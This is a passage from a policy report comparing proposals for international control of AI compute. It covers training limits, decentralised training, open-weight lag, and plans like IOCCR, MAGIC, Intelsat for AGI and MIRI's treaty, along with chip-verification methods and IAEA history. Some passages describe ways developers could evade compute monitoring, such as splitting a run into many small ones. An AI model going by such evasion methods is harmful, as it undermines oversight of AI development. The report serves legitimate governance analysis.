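A developer obeying the 10²⁴ FLOP limit could match Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, in a little under six years at the threefold rate and in less than three at the tenfold rate. By then, the limit would have to be below 10²² FLOP to hold capability constant, and 10²² FLOP is the level at which MIRI's draft treaty starts monitoring training runs.

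These calculations may exaggerate the problem, because a limit could itself slow efficiency gains. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more in larger training runs. One was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which most language models now use. In the comparison that Epoch AI reproduces, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Developers who could not keep enlarging their training runs would miss some of these gains.

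But that result is extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP from experiments with runs of at most 10¹⁸ FLOP. Epoch AI also thinks much of the progress came from better data, which a limit on computation would not stop. One way to improve data is distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 per cent of the training compute. Under a limit, developers would still have plenty of existing large models to use as teachers.

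### Training in many places

Within months of the proposal, Kembery (2024) warned in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* that small, decentralised and openly published models could undermine compute controls designed for a few giant data centres.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) separates two kinds of dispersed training. In one, a large company links its own data centres, as several developers of frontier models have already done. Power shortages give companies a reason to do this more. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes how they could build near power plants that each have a few hundred megawatts to spare and run the sites as one cluster. An authority could handle this by adding up the compute a company uses across all its sites. The steel quotas also applied to companies rather than to individual furnaces.

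The other kind links computers belonging to many people over the internet, with nobody in overall control. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) across continents this way. In one run, INTELLECT-1, the computers synchronised only once every 38 minutes, leaving little network traffic for an outside observer to notice. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* finds that such training is growing about twentyfold a year and is technically feasible at frontier scale, but considers these projects unlikely to gather frontier amounts of compute this decade.

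Training over the internet is therefore a bigger threat to a low limit than to a high one, and so is splitting a run among several cloud companies that do not compare records. Ansari gives the example of BLOOM, a language model that took 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP to train. Its developer could in theory have disguised the training as 58 separate runs of 10²² FLOP each.

### Running models and copying them

A limit on training also leaves most AI chips unrestricted. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI compute in 2025, for all purposes. Much of the rest runs finished models, so a developer could stay within the training limit and still make a model more capable by running it for longer on each answer.

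Running a model is also much harder to detect than training one. By Barnett's figures, a frontier model might take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. *Beyond Training* (2026) adds that many small, scattered deployments could together use as much compute as one big one, with none large enough to detect. Barnett's partial answer is that if a model became dangerous only when it used a great deal of compute, its user would probably need a large cluster, which the authority would already be watching.

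That answer works less well for open-weight models, whose trained weights anyone can download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model was 177 days behind.

Other measures give longer delays, though all are under a year. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026, and of six to seven months in hacking ability. *How far behind are open models?* found gaps of eight to ten months on tests with private questions, and four to six months on public tests, which developers can prepare for more easily.

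A model that trails the frontier can still do damage. In October 2026 Epoch AI described how GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. Each attack cost roughly $1,000. The High Authority could have cut off a steelmaker's coal, but a compute authority could not take back a model that thousands of people had downloaded. The largest open-weight models take up about a terabyte and fit on a portable drive.

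If an authority stopped large training runs everywhere, it would stop new open-weight models along with closed ones. The short lag between closed models and comparable open-weight ones is a problem mainly if some developers stay outside the system, or if the authority acts only after a dangerous model has appeared. It would then have a few months to persuade the other developers not to publish a similar model.

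### Who holds the supply chain?

The Community's six members had the mines and steelworks they wanted to regulate on their own territory. They imported some ore, scrap and coal, but the High Authority could inspect a steelworks without asking a seventh government. The compute supply chain runs through at least six countries on three continents, and an authority would lose control of something important if any of them stayed out:

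- Without the United States, it could not control the leading chip designs or most of the world's AI data centres.
- Without the Netherlands, it could not control the sale and servicing of ASML's lithography machines.
- Without Taiwan, it could not control the factories that make most advanced AI chips.
- Without South Korea, it could not control most of the fast memory those chips need, or Samsung's factories there.
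- Without Japan, it could not control much of the silicon, the specialised chemicals and the equipment that chip factories use.
- Without China, it could not control Chinese chip factories and data centres, or the developers of many of the best open-weight models.

A country that controls one essential step in chipmaking can block production much more easily than it can govern who uses the chips. The Community's original members would control little of the supply chain besides ASML. They could hold up new chip factories by refusing to sell ASML's machines, though the United States also has a say because ASML depends on American components. But they could not decide who used the chips that existing factories went on making.

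A wider group without China would include nearly the whole advanced supply chain. It could restrict China's access to the best chips, as the United States and its allies already do, but it could not inspect Chinese training runs. Those restrictions give China a reason to build its own supply chain, which would make the restrictions less effective over time.

Including China would also be difficult, because Beijing claims Taiwan and objects to its joining international bodies as a state. The World Trade Organization got around this by admitting Taiwan as a "separate customs territory". A compute authority might do the same, but its inspectors would need access to TSMC's factories, and Taiwan would be wary of letting officials from China take part in the inspections.

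### Extending the controls

Supporters of compute controls have two main replies to the problem of falling compute requirements. The authority could regulate chip production as well as chip use, or it could lower its limits as training became more efficient.

Barnett wants governments to track new chips and find those already sold, though he thinks following new chips from a few factories is considerably easier. He suggests requiring new chips to report their location and limiting how many chips small buyers, who would instead rent computing power from large cloud companies, can purchase directly. Most people who use AI through an app would notice no difference, but universities and small companies would lose the option of owning their machines and would have to trust a cloud company with confidential work. Ansari expects countries that import chips to object too, especially if the exporting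 countries could switch the chips off remotely.

Lowering the limit would affect many more people. If the limit fell from 10²⁴ to 3.7 × 10²² FLOP, three H100s could reach it in a year, instead of about 80. At 10²¹ FLOP, a single chip would reach it in about a month. The authority would have to watch university laboratories, small businesses and eventually some hobbyists, most of whom would be doing nothing dangerous.

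Sastry and colleagues wanted regulators to leave small-scale computing alone, partly to protect privacy. An authority that kept lowering its compute threshold would eventually have to regulate small-scale computing too, or accept that some dangerous training would escape regulation. Ansari cites a warning that thresholds low enough to stop attacks from miniature AI systems would significantly disrupt legitimate research and business. Barnett accepts that compute controls would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

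He would therefore also restrict research that makes AI training more efficient, and thinks governments would need some such restriction to hold back AI for more than a few months. Officials might have to keep track of leading researchers and interview them regularly. The coal and steel treaty did nearly the opposite, since it funded technical research and banned companies from agreeing to hold it back. Restricting research would also mean controlling the spread of ideas, which compute controls were supposed to make unnecessary.

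Without such restrictions, the authority's control over compute would not last long. If the compute needed to train a given model falls threefold a year, a model that takes 80 H100s a year to train today would take one H100 a year in four years' time. If it falls tenfold a year, that would take about two years. Faster chips would shorten both periods.

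## What forms of shared control have been proposed for AI?

Several writers want governments to put the largest computers, or the development of the strongest models, under common control, rather than only limit how private owners use their chips. They would do this while frontier AI still needs rare and expensive hardware. Most of their plans concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do almost all economically useful work at least as well as people. One plan models its executive directly on the Community's.

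### A High Authority for compute

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, a 2026 proposal, would create an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources (IOCCR). The IOCCR would gather most of the chips that train and run frontier models into one or a few secure facilities, starting with existing training centres. Research above a compute threshold would require its supervision, and the threshold would fall as algorithms improved. The IOCCR would also develop the most advanced models and share the technology with its members. Under the proposal, every leading AI country would ideally join eventually, but a few European states, perhaps just the Benelux countries, could start.

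An executive modelled on the High Authority would run the IOCCR at first. Member states would appoint its leaders for fixed terms, and a parliament could dismiss them. As the situation stabilised, states would get back a growing share of the compute to run approved models. The proposal suggests dividing it by quotas that reflect population and need better than today's distribution does. The United States has about 4 per cent of the world's people, so a quota that gave equal weight to population and existing compute would cut its share of compute from about 75 per cent to about 40.

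The plan's most unusual feature is how widely it would spread the power to stop an AI project. A large enough minority of member states could impose a pause even if the IOCCR's leaders wanted to continue. Members could also shut down computers with remote off-switches. The suggested threshold for triggering these is about 30 per cent of members, though it could be higher, possibly above half. At 30 per cent, three members out of ten could shut down a facility that the other seven wanted to keep running, which would make it hard for a group of states to protect a dangerous project.

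The IOCCR could also penalize a state by cutting off its access to the best models, then to all advanced models, and finally to computing power in general. Heavier penalties would need more votes. If all this failed, a single state could attack a facility with missiles, so the IOCCR would put its facilities far from cities. A government that left the IOCCR and kept its chips would face the same off-switches and possibly missile attacks.

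The author proposes using similar threats to persuade countries to join. European governments would announce, in deliberately vague terms, what kinds of AI development they would treat as a danger to themselves. They could respond to such development with trade restrictions and cyberattacks, and ultimately with strikes on data centres. The author is unsure whether this would do more good than harm. Britain faced no such threats when it refused to join the coal and steel pool in 1950.

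### Does the Community's history support the plan?

The author cites the Community as evidence that governments can create a powerful institution quickly. But its coal market opened 33 months after Schuman's announcement, which would be slow for AI. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, it would fall about twentyfold in that time. At recent growth rates, the training compute of leading models would increase more than eightyfold over the same period. The author expects governments to move faster when they face an imminent threat to their existence. That is possible, but the Community's history is not evidence for it.

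The IOCCR is also supposed to make decisions quickly once it exists. The Community's High Authority was a strong enough executive to act quickly, but it did not always do so. In 1960 it refused the Ruhr mines a single sales agency within about a month, but it had taken more than two years to replace their earlier cartel.

The author also likens the states' power to pause AI development to the Council's power to constrain the High Authority, but this comparison is weaker. Ministers constrained the High Authority mainly by refusing to let it restrict production, as they did with coal in 1959. In the IOCCR, a minority of states could impose a restriction that the executive opposed. The ECSC treaty did let the Council force production quotas on an unwilling High Authority, but only by a unanimous vote.

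The IOCCR would therefore make it easy to impose restraint, which was hard to do in the Community. That may be sensible for a dangerous technology, but the Council's record is no evidence that it would work. For example, three of ten members might threaten to shut down a data centre to win a trade dispute. According to the proposal, a threshold of about 30 per cent should be high enough to prevent such abuse, but nobody has tested this.

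### One legal laboratory

The idea of a single world AI project is older than the IOCCR. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed an institution that would be the only one in the world legally allowed to develop advanced AI. Governments that signed its treaty would ban all other training runs above a suggested limit of 10²⁴ FLOP and require cloud companies to block them. These governments would also refuse to sell advanced chips and chip-making equipment to countries that stayed out or broke the rules.

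Every country could join MAGIC and share its benefits, but only carefully chosen researchers would work there, perhaps in a neutral country such as Singapore. They would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4, one of the strongest at the time, and try to build equally capable ones that they could prove safe. If they failed, they would stop and wait for better ideas. Hausenloy and colleagues did not discuss whether governments would agree to MAGIC, and left open how members would vote or leave. *Taking control* (2023) adopted the plan and combined it with a global cap on compute.

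### Intelsat for AGI

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, proposes a more detailed plan in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). It models the plan on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites.

The project would have nine founding members. Five of them (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share intelligence. The other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) supply essential parts of the chip industry. Other governments, including China's, could buy shares later. Companies could also buy shares but would have no votes. Taiwan would not be a founder, because leaving it out might make China more willing to join.

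The United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares and the other founders would together hold 15 per cent. Another 10 per cent would go to countries that followed the rules, and later investors could buy the remaining 23 per cent. Votes would be proportional to shares, so the United States could decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need the support of two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

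The requirement for six founders to agree matters because shares held by companies would carry no votes. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent, only 77 per cent of the shares would carry votes, and the American 52 per cent would be 67.5 per cent of those, just over two-thirds. Forethought's draft treaty text omits this requirement. Under that text, the United States could then make even the major decisions alone if the project counted only voting shares.

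One or more private companies would develop the models under contract. Half the project's data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding member could shut them down. The project would encrypt its models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and give each founder a piece. Unlocking the weights would take six founders, which need not include the United States.

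Members would need the project's approval to train models above 10²⁷ FLOP outside it, and would have to let it check that these models could not do much AI research. The limit is a thousand times higher than MAGIC's and about twice what Grok 4 used, so no training run of known size would have needed approval. A country that broke the rules would lose its share of the profits and its trade in AI products. The draft treaty has no withdrawal clause, but members would have to replace it within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

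### A ban run by two governments

MIRI wants to prevent superintelligence for now instead of building it jointly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would let owners keep their chips, but they would have 120 days to move any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into a declared facility that inspectors could visit. In 2025, 16 of these chips cost about $500,000. Running at 40 per cent of full speed, they would take about five years to reach the agreement's training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, so a slightly smaller cluster outside these facilities could not break the limit quickly.

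The agreement would set a lower cap, 10²³ FLOP, on further training of existing models. New training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need on-site inspectors from both the United States and China to give written approval. An inspector from either country could therefore stop a fairly small training run in the other. The agreement would also restrict research into better training methods.

The United States and China would at first be the only members of the Executive Council, which would decide by consensus. Either country could veto the technical staff's decisions. In an emergency, the head of the technical staff could change the compute limits immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

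The consensus rule would also apply to surprise inspections of suspected sites, so China and the United States could each block inspections of their own sites. Each could also block a finding that it had broken the agreement. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, instead proposes a council of fifteen countries that would decide most matters by majority vote. A single country would find it harder to obstruct that council, but the United States and China would have less reason to join.

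Because of these vetoes, enforcement against the two strongest members would depend mainly on their spying on each other and on the agreement's "Protective Actions". These include sabotage by hacking, chip seizures and, as a last resort, military attacks on data centres.

A country could leave with twelve months' notice, but during that year it would have to give up or disable all its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment. It could still face Protective Actions afterwards. The United States would therefore have to dismantle most of its AI industry to leave.

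### Middle powers building together

Countries other than the United States and China could also develop models together without banning anyone else's. Under a plan co-written by the Paris Peace Forum, they would pool computing power, researchers and specialised data in a few main facilities. Member governments would supervise the project, but its managers would run it from day to day. Members could provide money, chips, data or people, and might receive rights to the models in proportion to their contributions.

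The plan is optimistic about finding enough researchers. By its count, 87 of the 100 most-cited researchers in machine learning either work outside the United States and China or come from other countries. But this includes people who now work for American companies and would have to be persuaded to leave.

Money may be a bigger problem. The paper projects that the cost of a leading computing cluster will rise from $3 billion in 2025 to about $21 billion in 2028. The European Union plans five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 AI chips each. At that minimum, the five would have 500,000 chips, a third of the number of H100s needed to match Colossus 2, although newer chips would narrow the gap. The paper argues that the project could make up for some of this shortfall with better methods, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek, which came close to the frontier while spending less.

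The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* proposes a similar laboratory for the European Union and trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. It would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years. Governments would control the board, and companies could only advise it. Partner institutions across the member countries would do most of the less sensitive research, while the laboratory's own teams would do the secret work at a central site.

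### How do the plans compare with the Community?

| Body | Members | Who holds the compute (or coal and steel) | Who decides | What it bans outside itself | How it stops breaches | How a member leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Community | Six states | Private and state companies | High Authority, with Council consent for the strongest measures | Nothing | Fines on companies; sanctions on states if the Council agrees | No exit clause; the treaty expired after 50 years |
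| IOCCR | A few willing states, then all AI powers | The IOCCR, in a few sites | A strong executive, but a minority of states can impose a pause | Research above a compute threshold | Loss of access, off-switches, missile strikes | No set procedure; off-switches or strikes if it keeps its chips |
| MAGIC | Any state that signs | MAGIC, for advanced AI | Left open | Training above about 10²⁴ FLOP | Blocks by cloud companies, export controls | Left open |
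| Intelsat for AGI | Nine founders, then other investors | The project, half of it in the United States | Members, by shares; 52% for the United States | Unapproved training above 10²⁷ FLOP | Loss of AI trade, kill switches | No exit clause; interim treaty |
| MIRI's draft agreement | The United States and China, then all states | Present owners, in declared sites | The United States and China, each with a veto | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP and some research | Sanctions, sabotage, military strikes | 12 months' notice, after giving up its large clusters |
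| Middle-power project | Willing states other than the United States and China | Members, who pool it | Member governments and appointed managers | Nothing | Left to members | Left to members |

Most of these bodies would go well beyond the Community. The High Authority owned no steelworks and never tried to stop Britain or the United States from making steel. To match MAGIC, the High Authority would have had to move Europe's most advanced steelmaking into its own plant and get the rest of the world to ban large furnaces. MIRI's agreement is closer to the Community on ownership, but its training ban would apply worldwide. The middle-power project would own more than the Community did but regulate much less.

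Intelsat is a better precedent for banning rivals. Its first agreements, signed in 1964, did not allow members to set up separate regional satellite systems. The Soviet Union, which never joined, launched its own system in 1971. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts that new agreements in 1973 gave members a procedure for setting up regional systems, and that regional competitors appeared in the 1980s. The ban therefore lasted less than a decade among allies, although Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communication for somewhat longer.

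All these plans involve more central control than inspection agencies or Haydn Belfield's proposal for four institutions, which relies heavily on national regulation and conditions on chip sales. They therefore face stronger objections.

### Too much power in one place

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* tentatively concludes that merging the West's AGI projects would be a mistake because it would concentrate power. A single project would have no Western competitors and closer ties to the American government, and the rest of the world would have less access to advanced AI. Forethought's Intelsat plan tentatively favours an international project, partly to stop any single country from controlling superintelligence. These views are compatible, since an international project could be more dangerous than several competing companies but safer than a project run by the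 American government alone.

The Intelsat plan relies mainly on democratic governments to insist on checks, because each would fear losing power to the others. This is plausible, and Intelsat provides some evidence for it. The United States began with about 60 per cent of the votes, but fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5 per cent from its partners. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously. However, Intelsat's satellites gave no member the means to overpower the others.

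MIRI admits that governments could misuse its proposed system, since it would track chips and researchers. It argues that the present course is worse because one to ten people might end up controlling superintelligence. But this prediction about what happens without an agreement gives no reason to think that the American and Chinese governments would use their joint power well. MIRI's suggested safeguards, such as narrow legal powers and transparency, are sensible but undeveloped.

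As a check on the IOCCR, states would keep off-switches and weapons that it could not control. Nobody has built a shared off-switch for the world's largest data centres, let alone one that would still work if their operators tried to disable it. The plan would also let the IOCCR use its most advanced AI for only a few purposes, but the IOCCR's own staff would help police those systems, which would be the most capable in the world.

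Small companies such as Meroni could take the Community's High Authority to court and win. MIRI's agreement would send disputes to its Executive Council, and Forethought's draft treaty has no court. Under either plan, a company that lost permission to train a model could not appeal to independent international judges.

### Slow decisions

Forethought warns that an international project might be so bureaucratic that it fell behind its competitors or handled a dangerous model incompetently. Forethought suggests reducing these risks by starting with a small group of countries and letting the United States decide routine matters.

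The history of Intelsat supports this answer fairly well. The United States passed a law in August 1962 committing itself to a global satellite system, and signed an agreement with its partners two years later. The first satellite went up in April 1965, and the network covered every continent by 1969. But the Americans had already ordered that satellite before the agreement, and the Europeans lacked the technology to build a rival. Today the United States depends on others for its AI chips. Forethought acknowledges that this gives allies more reason to hold out for better terms, which could slow the talks.

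The negotiators also saved time in 1964 by postponing their hardest disagreements. Talks to settle them began in 1969, and the new agreements took effect only in 1973. The delay did little harm because the satellite network was already working, but an AGI project could face its hardest decisions, such as whether to stop training a model, in its first few years.

The Centre for Future Generations would leave daily decisions to the laboratory's managers and strategy to governments, as the European Space Agency does. That arrangement has worked for building spacecraft, but the Centre worries that governments might steer money towards their own industries. It also expects the laboratory to need more checks as models become more dangerous, even if those checks slow the work.

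MIRI's agreement would allow a quick response to an emergency only if both powers wanted one. A country would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours of the Executive Council's decision to inspect it, but the Council would have no deadline for making that decision.

### One target for thieves

If the best models were all in one place, a spy or hacker would need to get in only once. *Should there be just one western AGI project?* finds that a single project would probably be harder for China to steal from, but that China might also put more effort into stealing from it, and leaves open whether security would improve overall.

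MAGIC would rely on extreme secrecy, with computers cut off from the internet, strict background checks and prison for leaks. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, as evidence that this can work, because the American military kept it secret from 1942 to 1946 although about 130,000 people worked on it. This is a bad example because, although the public did not know about the bomb until August 1945, the Soviet Union did. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, had given its agents detailed information about the design. Foreign intelligence services would also be the main threat to an AI project. Soviet scientists spent years turning Fuchs's information into a bomb, while someone who stole a model's weights could use them as soon as they had enough chips.

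Forethought proposes dividing the encrypted weights among the founders, if this is technically feasible. This would protect a stored copy, but a data centre's chips normally need the weights in usable form to run the model, and a thief with access to the machines might copy them then. The project would have to run its models on many machines at once to earn money for its shareholders.

The shared off-switches in the IOCCR plan could attract attackers too. A hacker who gained control of them might be able to shut down most of the world's frontier AI without stealing anything.

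### A dominant member

The United States would have so many votes in Forethought's proposed project that the other members might have little influence. Forethought accepts this to secure American participation, because it thinks the United States would otherwise probably develop AGI without its allies, who would then have no votes.

Forethought also expects the American share to be negotiable later. Its *AGI and World Government* argues for an arrangement with fixed voting power and a definite time limit. Similarly, Intelsat's 1973 agreements capped the American vote at 40 per cent and took management of the system away from an American company.

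But the United States agreed to those terms after its early lead had given it most of what it wanted, including a global network before the Soviet Union had one. Everyone had expected its technical advantage to shrink. An AGI project might instead make the leading country stronger by the time the members renegotiated, as Forethought recognises. If they could not agree on new terms, the old ones might continue, as Euratom's supply rules did after 1964.

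The kill switches and divided weights are supposed to stop the United States from seizing the project before then. They would be least reliable in the half of the data centres on American soil, where American soldiers could keep foreign officials out while engineers tried to remove the switches. The other founders could shut down their own half and refuse to unlock any stored weights, but the United States might already have a working copy of the model.

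## Would monitoring without pooled control be enough?

A government that would never let foreigners shut down its data centres might still let them count the chips inside. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, is the main test of monitoring alone. It has missed secret weapons work, and governments have failed to solve some of the problems it did uncover.

### From declaration to response

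A monitoring agency for compute would work in four steps.

1. Each government declares the advanced AI chips and large data centres on its territory, along with their owners and main uses.

2. The agency compares these declarations with other evidence, such as chipmakers' sales records, satellite pictures and its own visits.

3. If the figures do not match, it asks for an explanation or another visit. If it is still not satisfied, it reports the discrepancy to its member governments.

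4. The governments decide what to do. They might accept the explanation, stop selling chips to the country or impose wider sanctions.

Suppose a government declares 100,000 chips at one site, but chipmakers' records show that they delivered 120,000. If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its server and cooling, 100,000 chips would draw 140 megawatts at full load and 120,000 would draw 168. A power reading of 165 megawatts would support the chipmakers' figure. The agency would then know that the declaration was probably wrong, but not what the extra chips were doing.

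The IAEA cross-checks in a similar way, comparing what governments report with what inspectors collect and with outside information such as scientific papers and tips from other states (Krawec 2026, *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*). Nuclear sites must measure all their material and send the agency an itemised list. An AI version would list a data centre's chips, servers and networking equipment. Krawec thinks this has little chance in the short term because no international body has the power to demand such lists. A public database of news, patents and shipping records would be much easier, since independent researchers could build it without anyone's permission.

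Besides checking the declarations, an agency would have to look for large collections of undeclared chips, as Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*.

### Belfield's four institutions

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) presents the most developed design of this kind, which begins with national rules. Developers would notify their government before a very large training run, and later might have to submit a risk assessment and wait for approval. Data centres would report how customers used their chips, and regulators could block the release of a model that failed safety tests.

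An International AI Agency would then set common standards for these national rules and check that countries followed them. It would develop in five phases. Government AI safety institutes would test new models, share their methods and agree on standards at international summits. The agency would then begin monitoring, first by comparing companies' published promises with their conduct and later by checking chips remotely. Auditors would enter data centres only in the last phase, and they might examine a random selection of chips to limit the risk to trade secrets. Belfield calls inspections a long-term goal, noting that the IAEA settled its model inspection agreement thirteen years after it was founded.

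The Secure Chips Agreement, Belfield's third institution, would also start with monitoring. Every advanced AI chip would get a unique identity, and a registry would track it from manufacture to destruction. Reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to begin. Auditors would make random checks, and chipmakers would later build in security features, possibly including a way to disable chips remotely.

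In the agreement's final phase, members would also refuse to sell large quantities of the best chips to any country that the International AI Agency had not found compliant. Belfield takes this from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which makes exports of nuclear material conditional on IAEA safeguards. The agency still could not fine a company or stop a training run, but its findings would determine which countries could buy these chips in bulk from members.

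That would put real pressure on a country that imports its chips, but much less on the United States, which designs most of them. Belfield also expects the agency to consist of American allies, without China, because of US-Chinese rivalry, Chinese objections to export controls and fears of spying. Such an agency could hold allies and chip importers to common standards, but it would tell the United States and China almost nothing about each other.

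The fourth institution, an American-led project with allies and companies, would build the largest models itself. It is a form of pooled control, and Belfield compares it to the F-35 fighter programme. He ranks it above a purely private or purely American project on five of seven qualities, including safety and legitimacy, but last on feasibility.

### What the checks can establish

Ansari rates twenty hardware-based ways to monitor, verify and enforce rules on compute by how ready they are, from usable now to only an idea. The table lists those most relevant to monitoring.

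| Check | What it can establish | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Site inspection | How many chips a data centre holds, and of what kind | Ready now |
| Power and heat readings | That a large computing site exists, and roughly how hard it is working | Ready now |
| Cloud companies' records | Which customer used how many chips, and for how long | Ready now |
| Workload classification | Whether a cluster is probably training an AI model | Ready now if the operator cooperates |
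| Chip registry | Who should have each chip | Near-term |
| Location checks | Whether a chip is roughly where its owner says it is | Near-term, using software |
| On-chip meters | How many operations a chip has performed | Needs research and development |
| Training records | Whether a model came from the declared training run | Needs research and development |
| Confidential computing | Whether the declared code ran on the declared data | Needs research and development for treaty use |

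Power readings work best for the largest sites. The language model BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day in training, an average of 150 kilowatts. Today's biggest data centres approach a gigawatt, more than 6,000 times as much. But power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. Software that also analyses network traffic and chip activity has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy in cooperative settings. Ansari found no published figures on how often power readings alone would raise a false alarm.

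To check a chip's location, a trusted server sends it a coded question and times the reply. If the reply arrives within two milliseconds, the chip cannot be more than 300 kilometres away, because light could not make a longer round trip in that time. By one estimate, a worldwide system using a few dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

Training records would give much more detail. The developer would save copies of the model at intervals during a run. Inspectors would then choose a short stretch of the run, repeat the computation and check whether they got the same result. This could show that a model came from the run its developer declared. Researchers have not yet made the method secure and efficient enough for the largest models.

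On-chip meters are also years away. Ansari cites an estimate of eighteen months to four years to develop them, then four more years before enough of the world's chips have them. The adoption estimate may be too long, because new chips soon make up most of the world's computing power. Even with faster adoption, monitoring would have to rely mainly on export controls and inspections for several years.

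Baker and colleagues describe six ways to verify compliance, each of which could eventually be enough by itself: features inside chips, devices that record traffic between chips, sensors that measure power and other physical signs, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The last three rely on people and could start soonest because they need little new technology, but it is hard to know how well they would work. Baker and colleagues think states should not rely on the technical approaches until engineers have made substantial progress and tested them against determined opponents. Their study covers only the use of thousands of chips for several months, so it offers little evidence about smaller projects.

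Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, are more optimistic. They conclude that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today but could do so after five years of serious effort. They reach this conclusion even on the assumptions that training will spread across many small data centres and that algorithms will improve quickly. Their preferred method would let two rivals check each other without exchanging secrets:

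1. Equipment in a data centre records a short digital fingerprint of the code and data it processes.

2. The owner later brings the actual code and data to a neutral data centre, which both sides have helped to build and guard.

3. Computers there confirm that the material matches the fingerprint and test whether it followed the rules.

4. Only the result of the test leaves the neutral site.

The recording equipment could sit beside existing chips, so nobody would have to wait for a new generation. Harack and colleagues think engineers might need only several months of focused work to build and install it, although a complete system would take longer. Avoiding that wait is the main reason their timetable is shorter than Ansari's. Both timetables are long given how quickly AI training is becoming more efficient.

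Part of this already works on a small scale. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes a trial by Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the non-profit OpenMined. Each side inspected the test code before it ran on the other's private data, and neither saw the other's data. Harack thinks companies and regulators could use this method widely now. Ansari is more doubtful about using the underlying technology for treaties, because current versions cannot cover the thousands of chips in a large training run. They are judging different tasks, since testing a finished commercial model is much easier than verifying everything that went into making it. Harack agrees that the present technology might not withstand a determined great power.

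### What nuclear inspectors found and missed

Iraq before 1991 was mainly a failure of detection. It had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors who regularly visited its declared nuclear material found nothing missing. All the while, Iraq was secretly working on uranium enrichment, partly at Tuwaitha, a research centre the inspectors visited. The rules confined them to agreed parts of declared sites. After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council let inspectors go anywhere in Iraq, and within months they uncovered a weapons programme that employed thousands of people. Western intelligence agencies had also missed much of it.

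The IAEA then changed its methods. In 1992 its board reaffirmed the agency's right to demand special inspections of undeclared sites. In 1997 it approved the Additional Protocol, under which states report on more of their nuclear industry, accept visits to more places at short notice and let inspectors test for traces of nuclear material. But each state chooses whether to accept the protocol, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021.

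Detection worked in North Korea and gave governments more than thirteen years' warning before the country tested a bomb. The North Korean government said in 1992 that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation. Inspectors' samples suggested that it had separated plutonium several times and might have more than it had declared. When the IAEA asked to see two suspected waste sites in February 1993, North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agency reported it to the Security Council. A 1994 agreement with the United States froze North Korea's known plutonium production but collapsed in 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December, announced its withdrawal from the treaty again in January 2003, and tested a bomb in October 2006.

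Governments can also act against the evidence. In March 2003 the IAEA's director told the Security Council that inspectors had found no sign of a revived nuclear weapons programme in Iraq. He was right, but the United States and its allies invaded later that month.

In Iran, the inspectors had measured the most worrying material but then lost track of it. The agency counted 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, enough for up to ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and inspectors have not seen the uranium since, although they should normally verify such material every month, according to Newsday's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026). They also do not know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which they were due to visit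 on the day the bombing began.

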